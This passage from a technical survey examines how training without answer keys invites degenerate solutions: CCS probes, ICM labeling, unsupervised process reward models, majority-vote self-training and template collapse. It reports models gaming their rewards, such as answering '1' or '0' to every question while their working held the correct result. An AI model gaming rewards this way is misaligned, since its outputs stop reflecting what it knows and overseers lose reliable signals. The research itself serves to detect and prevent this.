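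So the deduction targets a trivial answer that was already worse than another one. The results in *Compute Aligned Training* fit this analysis. Despite the deduction, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning produced outputs clustered in a narrow, safe range, and it averaged 7.3 points with a single attempt. A training objective that gives more weight to the best responses in a batch spread the outputs out. It lowered the single-attempt average to between 5.4 and 5.8 but raised the expected best of 32 attempts from 8.9 to above 9.9. The paper did not compare training with and without the copying deduction.

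For lists of numbers, a deduction based on the constant-difference test would cover both identical and sequential answers. Visual Jigsaw and the reward of Zhang and colleagues penalize repeated numbers, and *REARANK* gives no credit for an unchanged list, but none of the rewards above deducts points for both. These projects therefore provide no published weight to copy and no ablation that tests such a deduction.

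A deduction for constant-difference answers would probably penalize correct responses far more often on short lists than on long ones. If a validity check already rejects repeated numbers, the constant-difference test catches only two more orderings, the sequence from 1 to K and its reverse. With three items, one of these is correct a third of the time, so the deduction would penalize many correct responses unless it exempted them. With nine items, that happens in about one in 181,000 puzzles, so the exemption hardly matters.

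The benefit would also be small, because a model could switch to another fixed ordering. In a randomly shuffled puzzle, the default sequence earns no more reward than other guesses, so even a tiny deduction would make it the worse choice. But a nine-piece puzzle has 362,878 other fixed orderings, which all pass the test and earn the same 1/9 on average.

Comparing answers across puzzles would catch a model that gives every puzzle the same ordering, without needing a list of forbidden patterns. In a batch of 256 nine-piece puzzles, the chance that any two have the same correct ordering is only about 9%, so a model that gives one ordering to dozens of puzzles is ignoring the pictures. The test would almost never flag a model that solves the puzzles. With three items, each ordering is correct for about a sixth of the puzzles, so the program would have to look for an ordering that appears much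 more often than that.

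## Labeling many items without an answer key: the same label everywhere

A program that shuffles a jigsaw puzzle can record where every tile belongs, but many labeling tasks have no answer key. Suppose a developer wants a model to mark 1,000 claims as true or false without one. A program can still measure how well the labels fit together and reward labelings in which each label is easy to predict from the others, but the model can score very well by marking every claim "true".

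A simple predictor that ignores the claims and uses only the labels shows why. If k of the n labels it is given are "true", it assigns the next one a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being "true". It predicts each of the 1,000 labels from the other 999. If all of them are "true", each label gets a probability p of 1,000/1,001, and the total surprise (the sum of −log₂ p) is about 1.4 bits. If half are "true" and half "false", each label gets 500/1,001, and the total is about 1,001 bits.

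A model that understands the claims can predict a mixed labeling much better than that. But even if it gives every correct label a probability of 90%, the correct labeling takes 152 bits to encode, about a hundred times as many as the uniform one. Real language models fall between these two predictors. A long run of "true" labels makes another "true" more likely, while an obviously false claim makes it less likely, so the advantage of the uniform labeling depends on the model and the task.

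*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, and shows that maximizing it amounts to looking for the answers with the shortest description. Labeling every item "true" has a very short description, so coherence alone can favor it. The paper's main theorem avoids this problem by combining coherence with accuracy on some labeled examples, because a uniform labeling gets half of those wrong if they are evenly split. For training with no labels, the paper offers only a conjecture about when coherence would lead to the same result.

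### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a language model has learned about a question even when its written answer is false. For each yes/no question, they wrote one statement that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A linear probe turned the model's activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

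Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalizes any departure from this:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))².

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement satisfies this condition without using the activations. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is zero. Used alone, the confidence loss also has a trivial solution, because a probe can output zero for both statements.

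| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row has the lowest possible loss, and a probe can reach it by answering "Yes" to every question. Both losses are calculated separately for each question, so neither penalizes this. A preprocessing step prevents it. Burns and colleagues averaged the activations of all the "Yes" statements and subtracted that average from each one's activation, then did the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe would not simply detect which word came last. After this step, the probe's raw outputs have the same average over both groups, so it can't rate the "Yes" statement above the "No" statement for every question in the training data.

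On ten data sets with equal numbers of each answer, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for asking the models directly. Direct asking rose to 67.2% when Burns and colleagues shifted the cutoff so that half the answers fell on each side. Correcting a lean toward one answer therefore accounted for about half of the difference. A probe trained with the true labels reached 83.7%. They justify the confidence loss with the algebra above, and their main results do not include a probe trained without it.

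Later work showed that ruling out the trivial solutions is not enough to make the probe find the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe that tracks this feature has the lowest possible loss. Such a probe sets p⁺ to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and sets p⁻ to the opposite, which makes both losses zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

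Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that training often finds a feature other than knowledge. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, while many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that CCS and similar methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) relates this to the preprocessing. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the words "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Bridle and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in mutual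 information.

### Mutual predictability

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a score much closer to the one in the example of the 1,000 claims. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels D that maximizes

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items) − I(D).

The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each item xᵢ, the program puts the other items and their labels into a prompt and records the probability a pretrained language model gives to the label yᵢ. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. Wen and colleagues added this term because giving every item the same label can inflate mutual predictability.

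Two simple rules defined a contradiction: two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

The penalty is weak by itself. Suppose every comparison appears in both orders and the model labels them all "true". Every item then contradicts its mirror image, and because the formula counts each pair twice, the penalty is 1 per item. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, so a uniform labeling can offset the penalty if its average log probability is just 0.02 higher than that of the correct labeling. In the example of the 1,000 claims, the difference was about 0.10, five times as much.

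Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U(D) still left many contradictions, so they made the program repair them during the search. When two labels conflict, the program picks the highest-scoring consistent combination for that pair. This works more like the validity check in a jigsaw reward than like a penalty subtracted from the score.

They tested the method with pretrained Llama models on four tasks: judging whether a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer is true when the question invites a common misconception (TruthfulQA), which of two assistant responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows percent accuracy on test items for each source of training labels. The last column gives the accuracy of the best CCS probe.

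| Task | ICM | Human or benchmark labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

Wen and colleagues tested the logical consistency remedy directly by also running the search without it. The search then almost always ended with the same label on every item on Alpaca, but seldom did on TruthfulQA, where the results were only moderately worse.

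This is probably because the model could predict the correct labels much more easily on TruthfulQA. With ICM's labels, it reached 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca, where what counts as a better response is vaguer. Similarly, on the four-field form, the fixed answer scored higher than the policy only when the policy was not accurate enough.

Under the TruthfulQA rule as Wen and colleagues state it, two different answers cannot both be true, so the program can't label every answer "true" but can label every answer "false". Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the actual check was stricter. Two answers given the same label had to have the same true label, and two given different labels had to have different true labels. Giving every answer the same label then fails the check if a question has both right and wrong answers,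 but the check leaks part of the answer key. If one answer is obviously wrong, the check can reveal that others are wrong as well. Some of the 90.9% may come from this leak.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 items. They had confirmed with Wen and colleagues that the settings were the same. They report the accuracy but not the mix of labels, so it is unclear whether the labels collapsed to one.

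They then tried the much simpler method of making the model's first guesses consistent and training the model on the result. This worked nearly as well as training on the true labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues had considered mutual predictability the most important part of their method. In the comments on their announcement post, *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who mentored follow-up experiments became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing", and another who was replicating the work thought consistency mattered much more. If these two are right, the consistency rule, which Wen and colleagues added to exclude a trivial answer, also accounts for much of the accuracy.

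### Finding the first wrong step

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* applies joint scoring to worked solutions to math problems. A process reward model evaluates a solution step by step, and training one normally requires people to mark the errors. The label for a solution with T steps is a number j, which is the position of the first wrong step, or T + 1 if no step is wrong.

Each label j is the position of the first wrong step in a solution. To score a batch of labels, the program writes out about 13 solutions in a row, with a plus sign after each step before step j and a minus sign after step j. It then adds up the log probabilities that a language model gives to those signs. The model predicts each sign from the text before it, including earlier solutions and their signs, so a repeated pattern makes the next sign easier to predict. In preliminary experiments, this score encouraged two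 trivial labelings, one that marks the first step as wrong in every solution (j = 1) and one that marks no step as wrong in any solution (j = T + 1, where T is the number of steps).

Their correction gives each solution a weight of

W = 1 + log √(T + 1),

so that a long solution, which has more possible error positions, counts for more. S_max is the sum of the weights of all the solutions in the batch, and S_corner is the sum for those with either of the two default labels. The correction is

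−max(0, S_corner − B), where B = (1 − ρ) × S_max.

The program divides this by the number of solutions and adds the result to the joint score. With the usual setting of ρ = 0.25, the budget B is 75% of the total weight, and the correction is zero until the default labels exceed B.

For example, if there are 13 solutions with six steps each, every solution has a weight of 1.97, so S_max is 25.6 and the budget B is 19.2. Nine default labels weigh 17.8, which is within the budget, so the correction is zero. Ten weigh 19.7, which is 0.5 over. If all 13 solutions have a default label, the excess is 6.4, which lowers the score by 0.49 per solution.

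The budget protects ordinary batches, in which many solutions may really have no errors. Unlike the λ penalty on the four-field form, the correction subtracts nothing for a batch with nine error-free solutions out of 13. But a model can also mark nine solutions as error-free without reading them and get no penalty. The correction also doesn't cover a model that marks the second step as wrong in every solution, although that labeling is as repetitive as the two defaults.

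The researchers tested the correction by training models with different values of ρ and found no significant differences in performance or in the entropy of the predictions. The exact size of the budget therefore mattered little. The paper does not describe a run without the correction, so the comparison doesn't show that the correction was necessary. The evidence that the trivial labelings were a real danger comes from the preliminary experiments.

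The training objective also includes an entropy bonus, weighted by γ, which keeps the model from becoming certain of one position too early. The researchers compared three values of γ and chose 3. With γ = 1, the entropy fell almost to zero by step 400. This run had the highest joint score of the three, but the researchers warn that the score may reflect spurious patterns in the scoring function rather than better error detection. With γ = 9, the model stayed close to guessing evenly among all positions.

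The final model had not collapsed. The researchers tested it on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error. They measured the F1 score, which here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. Either trivial labeling has zero accuracy on one of these groups, so its F1 is zero. The trained model scored 58.3 out of 100 on grade-school problems and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The same language model scored 49.8 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately without this training.

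### A deduction with no threshold

A practitioner's post on the Hugging Face forum, *Generating More Varied Trajectories During Inference for GRPO*, describes a penalty that applies to every response. The task had an answer key. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered three yes/no subquestions and a main question, whose answer is "yes" only if all three subquestion answers are "yes". The reward gave 1.0 for a correct main answer and 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3 for correct subquestion answers. It deducted 1.0 if the main answer contradicted the subquestion answers, and 0.5 if the model answered "no" to all three subquestions.

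If "false" means "no" (it could also mean that all three were wrong), the deduction lowers the reward for many correct responses. Under the prompt, the model had to answer "no" to everything if the answer to the first subquestion was "no". A correct response to such an item earns 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A response that wrongly changes the first subanswer to "yes" loses 0.15 for the error but avoids the deduction, so it earns 1.6 − 0.15 = 1.45.

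After 2,700 training steps with 32 responses per prompt, the model was slightly worse than before. The practitioner thought this was because the model gave nearly the same short answer every time, which left GRPO little to compare. That is plausible, and the deduction may have made things worse, but a single run with several penalties can't separate the two causes. For the next attempt, the practitioner planned to score only the three subanswers, with +1 or −1 for each and a bonus for getting all three right.

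### When the same label is correct everywhere

Sometimes it is correct to give every item the same label. If an overseer collects the commands an AI agent runs on a computer to look for malicious ones, all or nearly all of the commands may be safe.

CCS can't give every item in its own training data the same label. It subtracts the average of the "Yes" statements from each one, which removes much of what they have in common. If "Yes, this is safe" is true for every item, that includes their truth. A linear probe must then rate "No" at least as high as "Yes" for at least one safe item.

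In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much training only on items with the same label harms a method's ability to judge new items of both kinds. When they trained CCS only on correct math solutions, it became significantly worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When they trained it only on incorrect solutions, it did as well as with a balanced set or better. This surprised them because the argument about subtracting averages applies there too.

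They also trained several methods on sequences of computer commands, with 99% or 100% of the sequences safe. They measured the probability that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. No method that learned from these sequences exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers instead of the command data reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

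Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM but a related method that takes less compute, in which the model labels some items and then sees its own labels as examples in the next prompt. If every item had the same true label, how ICM would handle them would depend on the kind of item. In the Alpaca task, this case can't arise if every comparison appears in both orders, because exactly half of the statements are then true. Adding the reversed comparisons makes the trivial answer wrong by construction, as shuffling the pieces of a puzzle does. Separate command sequences have no reversed versions and do not contradict one another, so the consistency term is zero for every labeling, and mutual predictability favors "all safe" whether or not it is true.

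The correction for process reward models can make a correct labeling score lower than an incorrect one. Suppose all 13 six-step solutions in a batch are free of errors. Labeling them correctly exceeds the budget, and each solution that the model falsely marks as having an error reduces the excess by up to 1.97. If we ignore the effect on the other solutions, marking a solution's last step as wrong raises the total score whenever the language model gives that step more than about a 12% chance of being wrong. The incentive disappears once four of the 13 solutions are falsely marked, because the default labels are then back within the budget.

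## Training on the model's own majority vote: one answer to every question

A model can also supply its own answer key by voting. It answers the same question many times, and a program rewards every response that matches the most common answer. This majority-vote reward can raise accuracy almost as much as a real answer key does, but a model that answers "1" to every question also gets the maximum reward.

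### From votes to rewards

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a typical version. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program draws 16 math questions, and the model writes 32 responses to each.
2. For each question, the program finds the most common final answer, leaving out responses in which it can't find one.
3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.
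4. The training algorithm updates the model, and the next step uses new votes from the updated model.

Suppose eight responses to a question give the answer 12 five times, 10 twice and 7 once. The five responses with 12 earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.625 and the advantages are +0.375 and −0.625. The update makes 12 more likely, and would be the same if the correct answer were 10.

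The average reward for a question equals the share of responses that give the most common answer, so it reaches 1 only when all the responses agree. Any policy that always gives the same answer to a given question therefore earns the maximum, whether it solves every question or answers "1" to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under this reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that answers "0" to every math problem.

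This argument assumes that the reward depends only on agreement, but training often subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Shafayat and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.001. Raising the agreement on a question from 50% to 100% adds 0.5 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty for a divergence of 500. Always giving a final answer that the starting model would choose one time in a thousand produces a divergence of about 7, so the penalty was far too weak to rule out the trivial answer.

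Even if a policy is optimal, training may not find it. Once all the responses to a question agree, the model learns nothing more from it. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, it settled on a single response to nearly every problem and then stopped changing. Its accuracy stayed high because each problem still had its own answer. The researchers suspect that large training sets are more dangerous because the model keeps getting new questions on which its responses disagree, and always writing the same answer raises agreement on all of them at once.

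### Collapse on math and science questions

Shafayat and colleagues observed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model. They trained it on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a competition-training website, and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. At first, its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the answer key. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the other model's final score, and then fell sharply.

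The reward and the KL divergence both jumped as accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. The text was close to random, so a measure of how varied the responses were would have given the model a high score even though its final answer was always the same.

Collapse took longer on easier problems. On MATH, a set of 12,000 problems, it appeared only after more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH.

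In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a collapse in which the reasoning stayed intact. They trained several small models on 1,024 questions each, taking the majority vote over 16 responses and using the first eight for the update. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

Two of the model's responses from step 846 answered questions about a sucrose solution and a moment of inertia. In both cases, the working contained the correct result, 68.4 grams and the formula τ₀/k respectively, but the final answer was 0. Every response in each group ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward. As with the logic models that Bottman and Oblomkov probed, the model still had useful information about the answer but no longer reported it.

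Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving among the models that Rahman and colleagues trained this way. It has half as many parameters as the model that answered 0 but was trained on far more mathematical text before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on math problems while its reward rose.

### Why wrong votes can still help

It is surprising that the reward works, because on any single question voting only reinforces the answer that the model already prefers. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that on questions outside the training set, the majority answer changed from wrong to correct about three times as often as it would from chance differences between samples alone.

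Their explanation is that all questions share the model's parameters, so the update for one question also changes the responses to the others. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own contribution to the update. In one batch of 256 questions, 76 had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of those 76.

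Wrong labels do damage if their errors point in the same direction. Suppose 64 questions have wrong labels, and each adds an error of length 1 to the update. The errors sum to a length of 64 if they all point the same way, but only about √64 = 8 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The contributions from correct labels share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions and outweighs unrelated errors in a large enough batch.

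Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models by comparing the update from majority votes with the update from the answer key. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way. After a correction for sampling noise, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. (Noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

They also corrupted an answer key in two ways. Flipping each reward at random with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of the rewards shrinks it to 40% of its length without changing its direction. The measurements confirmed this. When they instead flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

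A drift toward answering "1" on every question is an error that all the questions share. It may begin on hard questions, where a model that can't find the answer falls back on the same few guesses. If "1" wins the vote on many of them, those wrong labels reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. This would explain why training on DAPO led to an earlier collapse than training on MATH, although Wilson and colleagues did not study a collapsing model. Their result applies to one update at a time, and the model trained with the answer key finished ahead even in their runs.

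### Easier questions and better preparation

If hard questions start the drift, removing them should delay it. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO and trained for three full passes without a collapse. The model did about as well as one trained with the answer key on the whole set. They chose the easy questions either by the starting model's accuracy or by how often its responses agreed. Both methods worked, and the second needs no answer key.

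They caution that this may only postpone the problem. On the easy questions, the average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. The model may have avoided collapse mainly because it had almost stopped changing.

Rahman and colleagues instead improved the model before majority-vote training. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 worked solutions that included the full reasoning, and majority-vote training then raised its math scores. Majority-vote training did not raise the scores when the model had been prepared on the same problems with the reasoning removed. The gains were larger when the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, but this extra training didn't help without the worked reasoning.

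Both remedies change the comparison that the four-field form illustrated, where the trivial answer wins only if the model is not accurate enough. They don't change the reward, so giving the same answer to every question would still earn the maximum.

### Taking the votes from elsewhere

A simple way to remove that incentive is to collect the votes once, before training. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every question and used the winning answers as a fixed answer key. A policy that always answers "1" then earns a reward only on questions whose stored answer is 1. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was about as high. Many of the stored answers are wrong, but Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests that this does limited damage as long as the errors are unrelated.

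They also tried stopping training early. With the answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems, they could see when accuracy peaked, which happened at nearly the same step on all the test sets. Stopping there keeps the best version of the model but gives up any later improvement.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested two other sources of votes. In the first, another version of each question supplies the label. If x′ is a rephrased version of question x, a response y to x earns

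r(y) = 1 if its answer equals the most common answer to x′, and 0 otherwise.

Responses to x′ earn their reward from the votes on x in the same way. This penalizes answers that depend on a question's wording. But a model that answers "1" to everything also answers "1" to the rephrased question, so it still earns the maximum reward.

In the second method, a slowly changing copy of the model, called the teacher, does the voting. After each step, the program updates the teacher's parameters by

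teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × model,

where α is close to 1 and increases during training, so the teacher changes less and less. If the model suddenly starts answering "1" to everything, the teacher still gives varied answers and the new habit earns little. A slow drift could carry the teacher along with it, which can't happen with a fixed set of labels. On the other hand, the teacher's labels can improve as the model does.

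The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH. The last column is the unweighted average of the four tests.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own votes | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 58.6 |
| Votes on the rephrased question | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 60.3 |
| Teacher's votes | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 | 60.3 |
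| Teacher's votes on the rephrased question | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 | 59.9 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 | 60.3 |

All three variants did better on average than the model's own votes, and two of them matched the answer key. But the model in the first row had clearly not collapsed, since it solved 90% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The gains of 1.3 to 1.7 points therefore show that the labels were somewhat better, but they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a remedy preserves when a model would otherwise collapse. On the hardest test, AIME 2024, all three variants scored below plain voting.

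### Rewarding disagreement

A more direct remedy is to favor questions or responses that show some variety. One example is the weighting in *From the Inside Out*, which multiplies every advantage for a question q by

w(q) = exp(D(q)) / Σ exp(D(qₖ)) if D(q) ≤ 0.1 × G, and w(q) = 1 otherwise.

D(q) is the number of distinct answers among the G responses, and the sum runs over all questions in the batch. With 32 responses, the weight affects questions with three or fewer distinct answers. If a batch has four questions with two, three, three and eight distinct answers, the question with two gets a weight of about 0.002 and those with three get about 0.007, so the program nearly removes all three from the update.

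The weight slows the final approach to unanimity but doesn't reverse it. Since the weight is always positive, a response that agrees with the majority still has a positive advantage. Once every response agrees, the advantages are zero and the weight has no effect. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with their full method, which also includes a refined way of voting, the share of responses that agreed with the majority rose more slowly than under plain voting and leveled off at a lower value.

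They also tested the weights separately. The table shows accuracy averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. All the models trained on the test questions, but only those in the last column trained with the answers.

| Model | Voting without weights | Voting with weights | Change | Answer key, without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5 | 53.3 | +0.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2 | 57.9 | +0.8 | 61.2 |
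| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.8 | 43.9 | +0.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 33.3 | +0.9 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2 | 63.5 | +0.3 | 63.2 |

Average accuracy rose for all five models, but by less than one point each. Accuracy fell in seven of the 15 combinations of model and test. On this evidence, the weights had at most a small effect on accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, they closed only about 3% of the gap between voting and the answer key.

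*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* combines a different kind of self-reward with a bonus for unusual reasoning. The main reward looks at the steps that lead to an answer. Consistency is the share of steps at which the model gives the response's own final answer a higher probability than any other sampled answer. Volatility marks how late in the response some other answer was still ahead. For each group of G responses with the same final answer, the reward is

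r = (1/G) × |Σ Con × (cos Vol, sin Vol)|,

where the bars stand for the length of the summed vector. If all the volatilities in a group are equal, this is just the average consistency, and differences between them lower it.

This reward could catch the sucrose response early. If a few other responses still ended in 68.4 and the working made that answer more probable than 0, the responses ending in 0 would have low consistency. But once the model gives 0 the highest probability at every step, those responses have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0, so they earn the maximum reward.

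Zhang and colleagues call this bonus a curiosity reward. It is the average of −log p over the tokens in the next step, minus a penalty that is smallest when the model assigns all tokens equal probability. Both parts favor unpredictable text, whatever the final answer, so the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, which wrote nearly random text and then "1", would have earned a high curiosity reward.

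With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the complete method scored between 0.1 and 0.4 points higher than majority voting on six of seven tests. On the seventh, AMC-23, it scored 2.5 points higher, a difference of one question. The models trained with majority voting had not collapsed either, so this comparison can't show whether the method prevents collapse.

### How strong exploration has to be

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large such a term must be. They use "exploration" for anything in the reward or the training loss that keeps a model's responses spread over many answers. Their model follows the probabilities of n possible answers to a single question. The reward for an answer is the probability that another response agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength c pulls every answer toward the same probability, 1/n. They proved that there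 are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, training almost always ends with one answer holding more than half of the probability, and it is the answer that was ahead at the start.
- If c is above n / (4(n − 1)), training always ends with all the answers equally likely.
- In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. Suppose one answer starts ahead and the other nine are equally likely. If the leader starts with a probability M below one half, preventing it from taking over requires

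c > n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M).

That is 0.18 for a leading answer that starts at 20% and 0.23 for one that starts at 30%, so a weaker term is enough if it acts early.

The exploration term can't correct a wrong majority, however strong the term is. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the correct one 20%. Pulling both toward 10% narrows the gap but never puts the correct answer ahead. Hwang and Hwang proved that any exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. It can still keep the correct answer among the responses, where a separate checking program might find it.

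Wilson and colleagues did find wrong majorities turning into correct ones. This is compatible with Hwang and Hwang's proof because the proof describes one question in isolation. In a real model, learning from other questions can correct the majority answer, and the exploration term only keeps the correct answer available until that happens.

Hwang and Hwang also analyzed a bonus for rare answers, which designers can add to the majority-vote reward. Suppose the bonus is c × −log(f), where f is the share of responses that give the same answer. When G − 1 of the G responses agree and one differs, the majority earns 1 more from the vote. The single response earns c × log(G − 1) more from the bonus. It therefore has the higher total only if

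c > 1 / log(G − 1).

With natural logarithms, the bonus must be at least 0.37 for 16 responses and 0.24 for 64 to stop the final step toward unanimity.

This threshold holds if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the advantage of agreeing with the majority. A bonus that the program adds afterward isn't scaled up, and Hwang and Hwang calculated that it must be about two to three times as large to prevent collapse.

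They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, and collapse stopped at around the predicted strength in both versions. Adding the bonus before the division kept more correct answers among the responses and raised pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 responses is correct. But pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, was lower than with plain majority voting, because voting concentrates the model on its most common answer, which is often right.

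The bonus makes answering "1" to every question unstable, but it doesn't require the answers to depend on the question. A model that answers "1", "2", "3" and "4" equally often, whatever the question, still gives varied answers within each group. A program can detect this only by comparing responses to different questions.

### The same template for every prompt

Wang, Gui and colleagues use the term "template collapse" for this pattern in a model's reasoning, which they observed in the agents they studied for *RAGEN-2*. They compare it to a student who memorizes one essay structure and fills in the blanks for every topic.

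Entropy doesn't detect template collapse because it measures only how much responses to the same prompt vary. Rahman and colleagues saw a related problem even when they trained with an answer key. On math problems, Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's, but Llama improved less on new problems, and its reasoning often failed to support its final answer.

Wang and colleagues track mutual information instead. They count how often a piece of reasoning fits its own prompt best. They also take its log probability under that prompt and subtract the log of its average probability under all N prompts in the batch. The difference is zero if the reasoning is equally probable under every prompt, and log N (about 4.2 for 64 prompts) if only its own prompt could have produced it. The program can compute this from responses it already has, without a second model.

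In Qwen2.5-3B trained without a remedy, this dependence on the prompt declined early, while entropy stayed high. Task success fell only later, so measuring the dependence gave advance warning. A format check gave no such warning, because some models kept producing almost perfectly formatted responses after their reasoning had stopped depending on the prompt.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward, so the reward provides almost no direction. Other parts of the training loss, such as the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, act with the same strength on every prompt. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied, the reward's contribution to the update grew with that variation, while that of the other terms stayed flat. On the prompts with the least variation, the update consists mostly of noise and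 the effects of these other terms, which have nothing to do with the prompt.

To fix this, they leave those prompts out. After each round, the program computes the variance of the rewards for each prompt, ranks the prompts from highest to lowest, and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance. For example, if four prompts have variances of 0.25, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, the total is 0.50. With a share of 90%, the program keeps the first two and discards the others.

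The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's highest success rates, in percent, with and without this filter. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, FrozenLake is a navigation task with slippery ground, and the other two are math tasks.

| Algorithm | Filter | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 12.9 | 67.0 | 92.6 | 97.9 | 67.6 |
| PPO | Yes | 28.9 | 77.9 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 74.5 |
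| GRPO | No | 12.1 | 70.9 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 67.5 |
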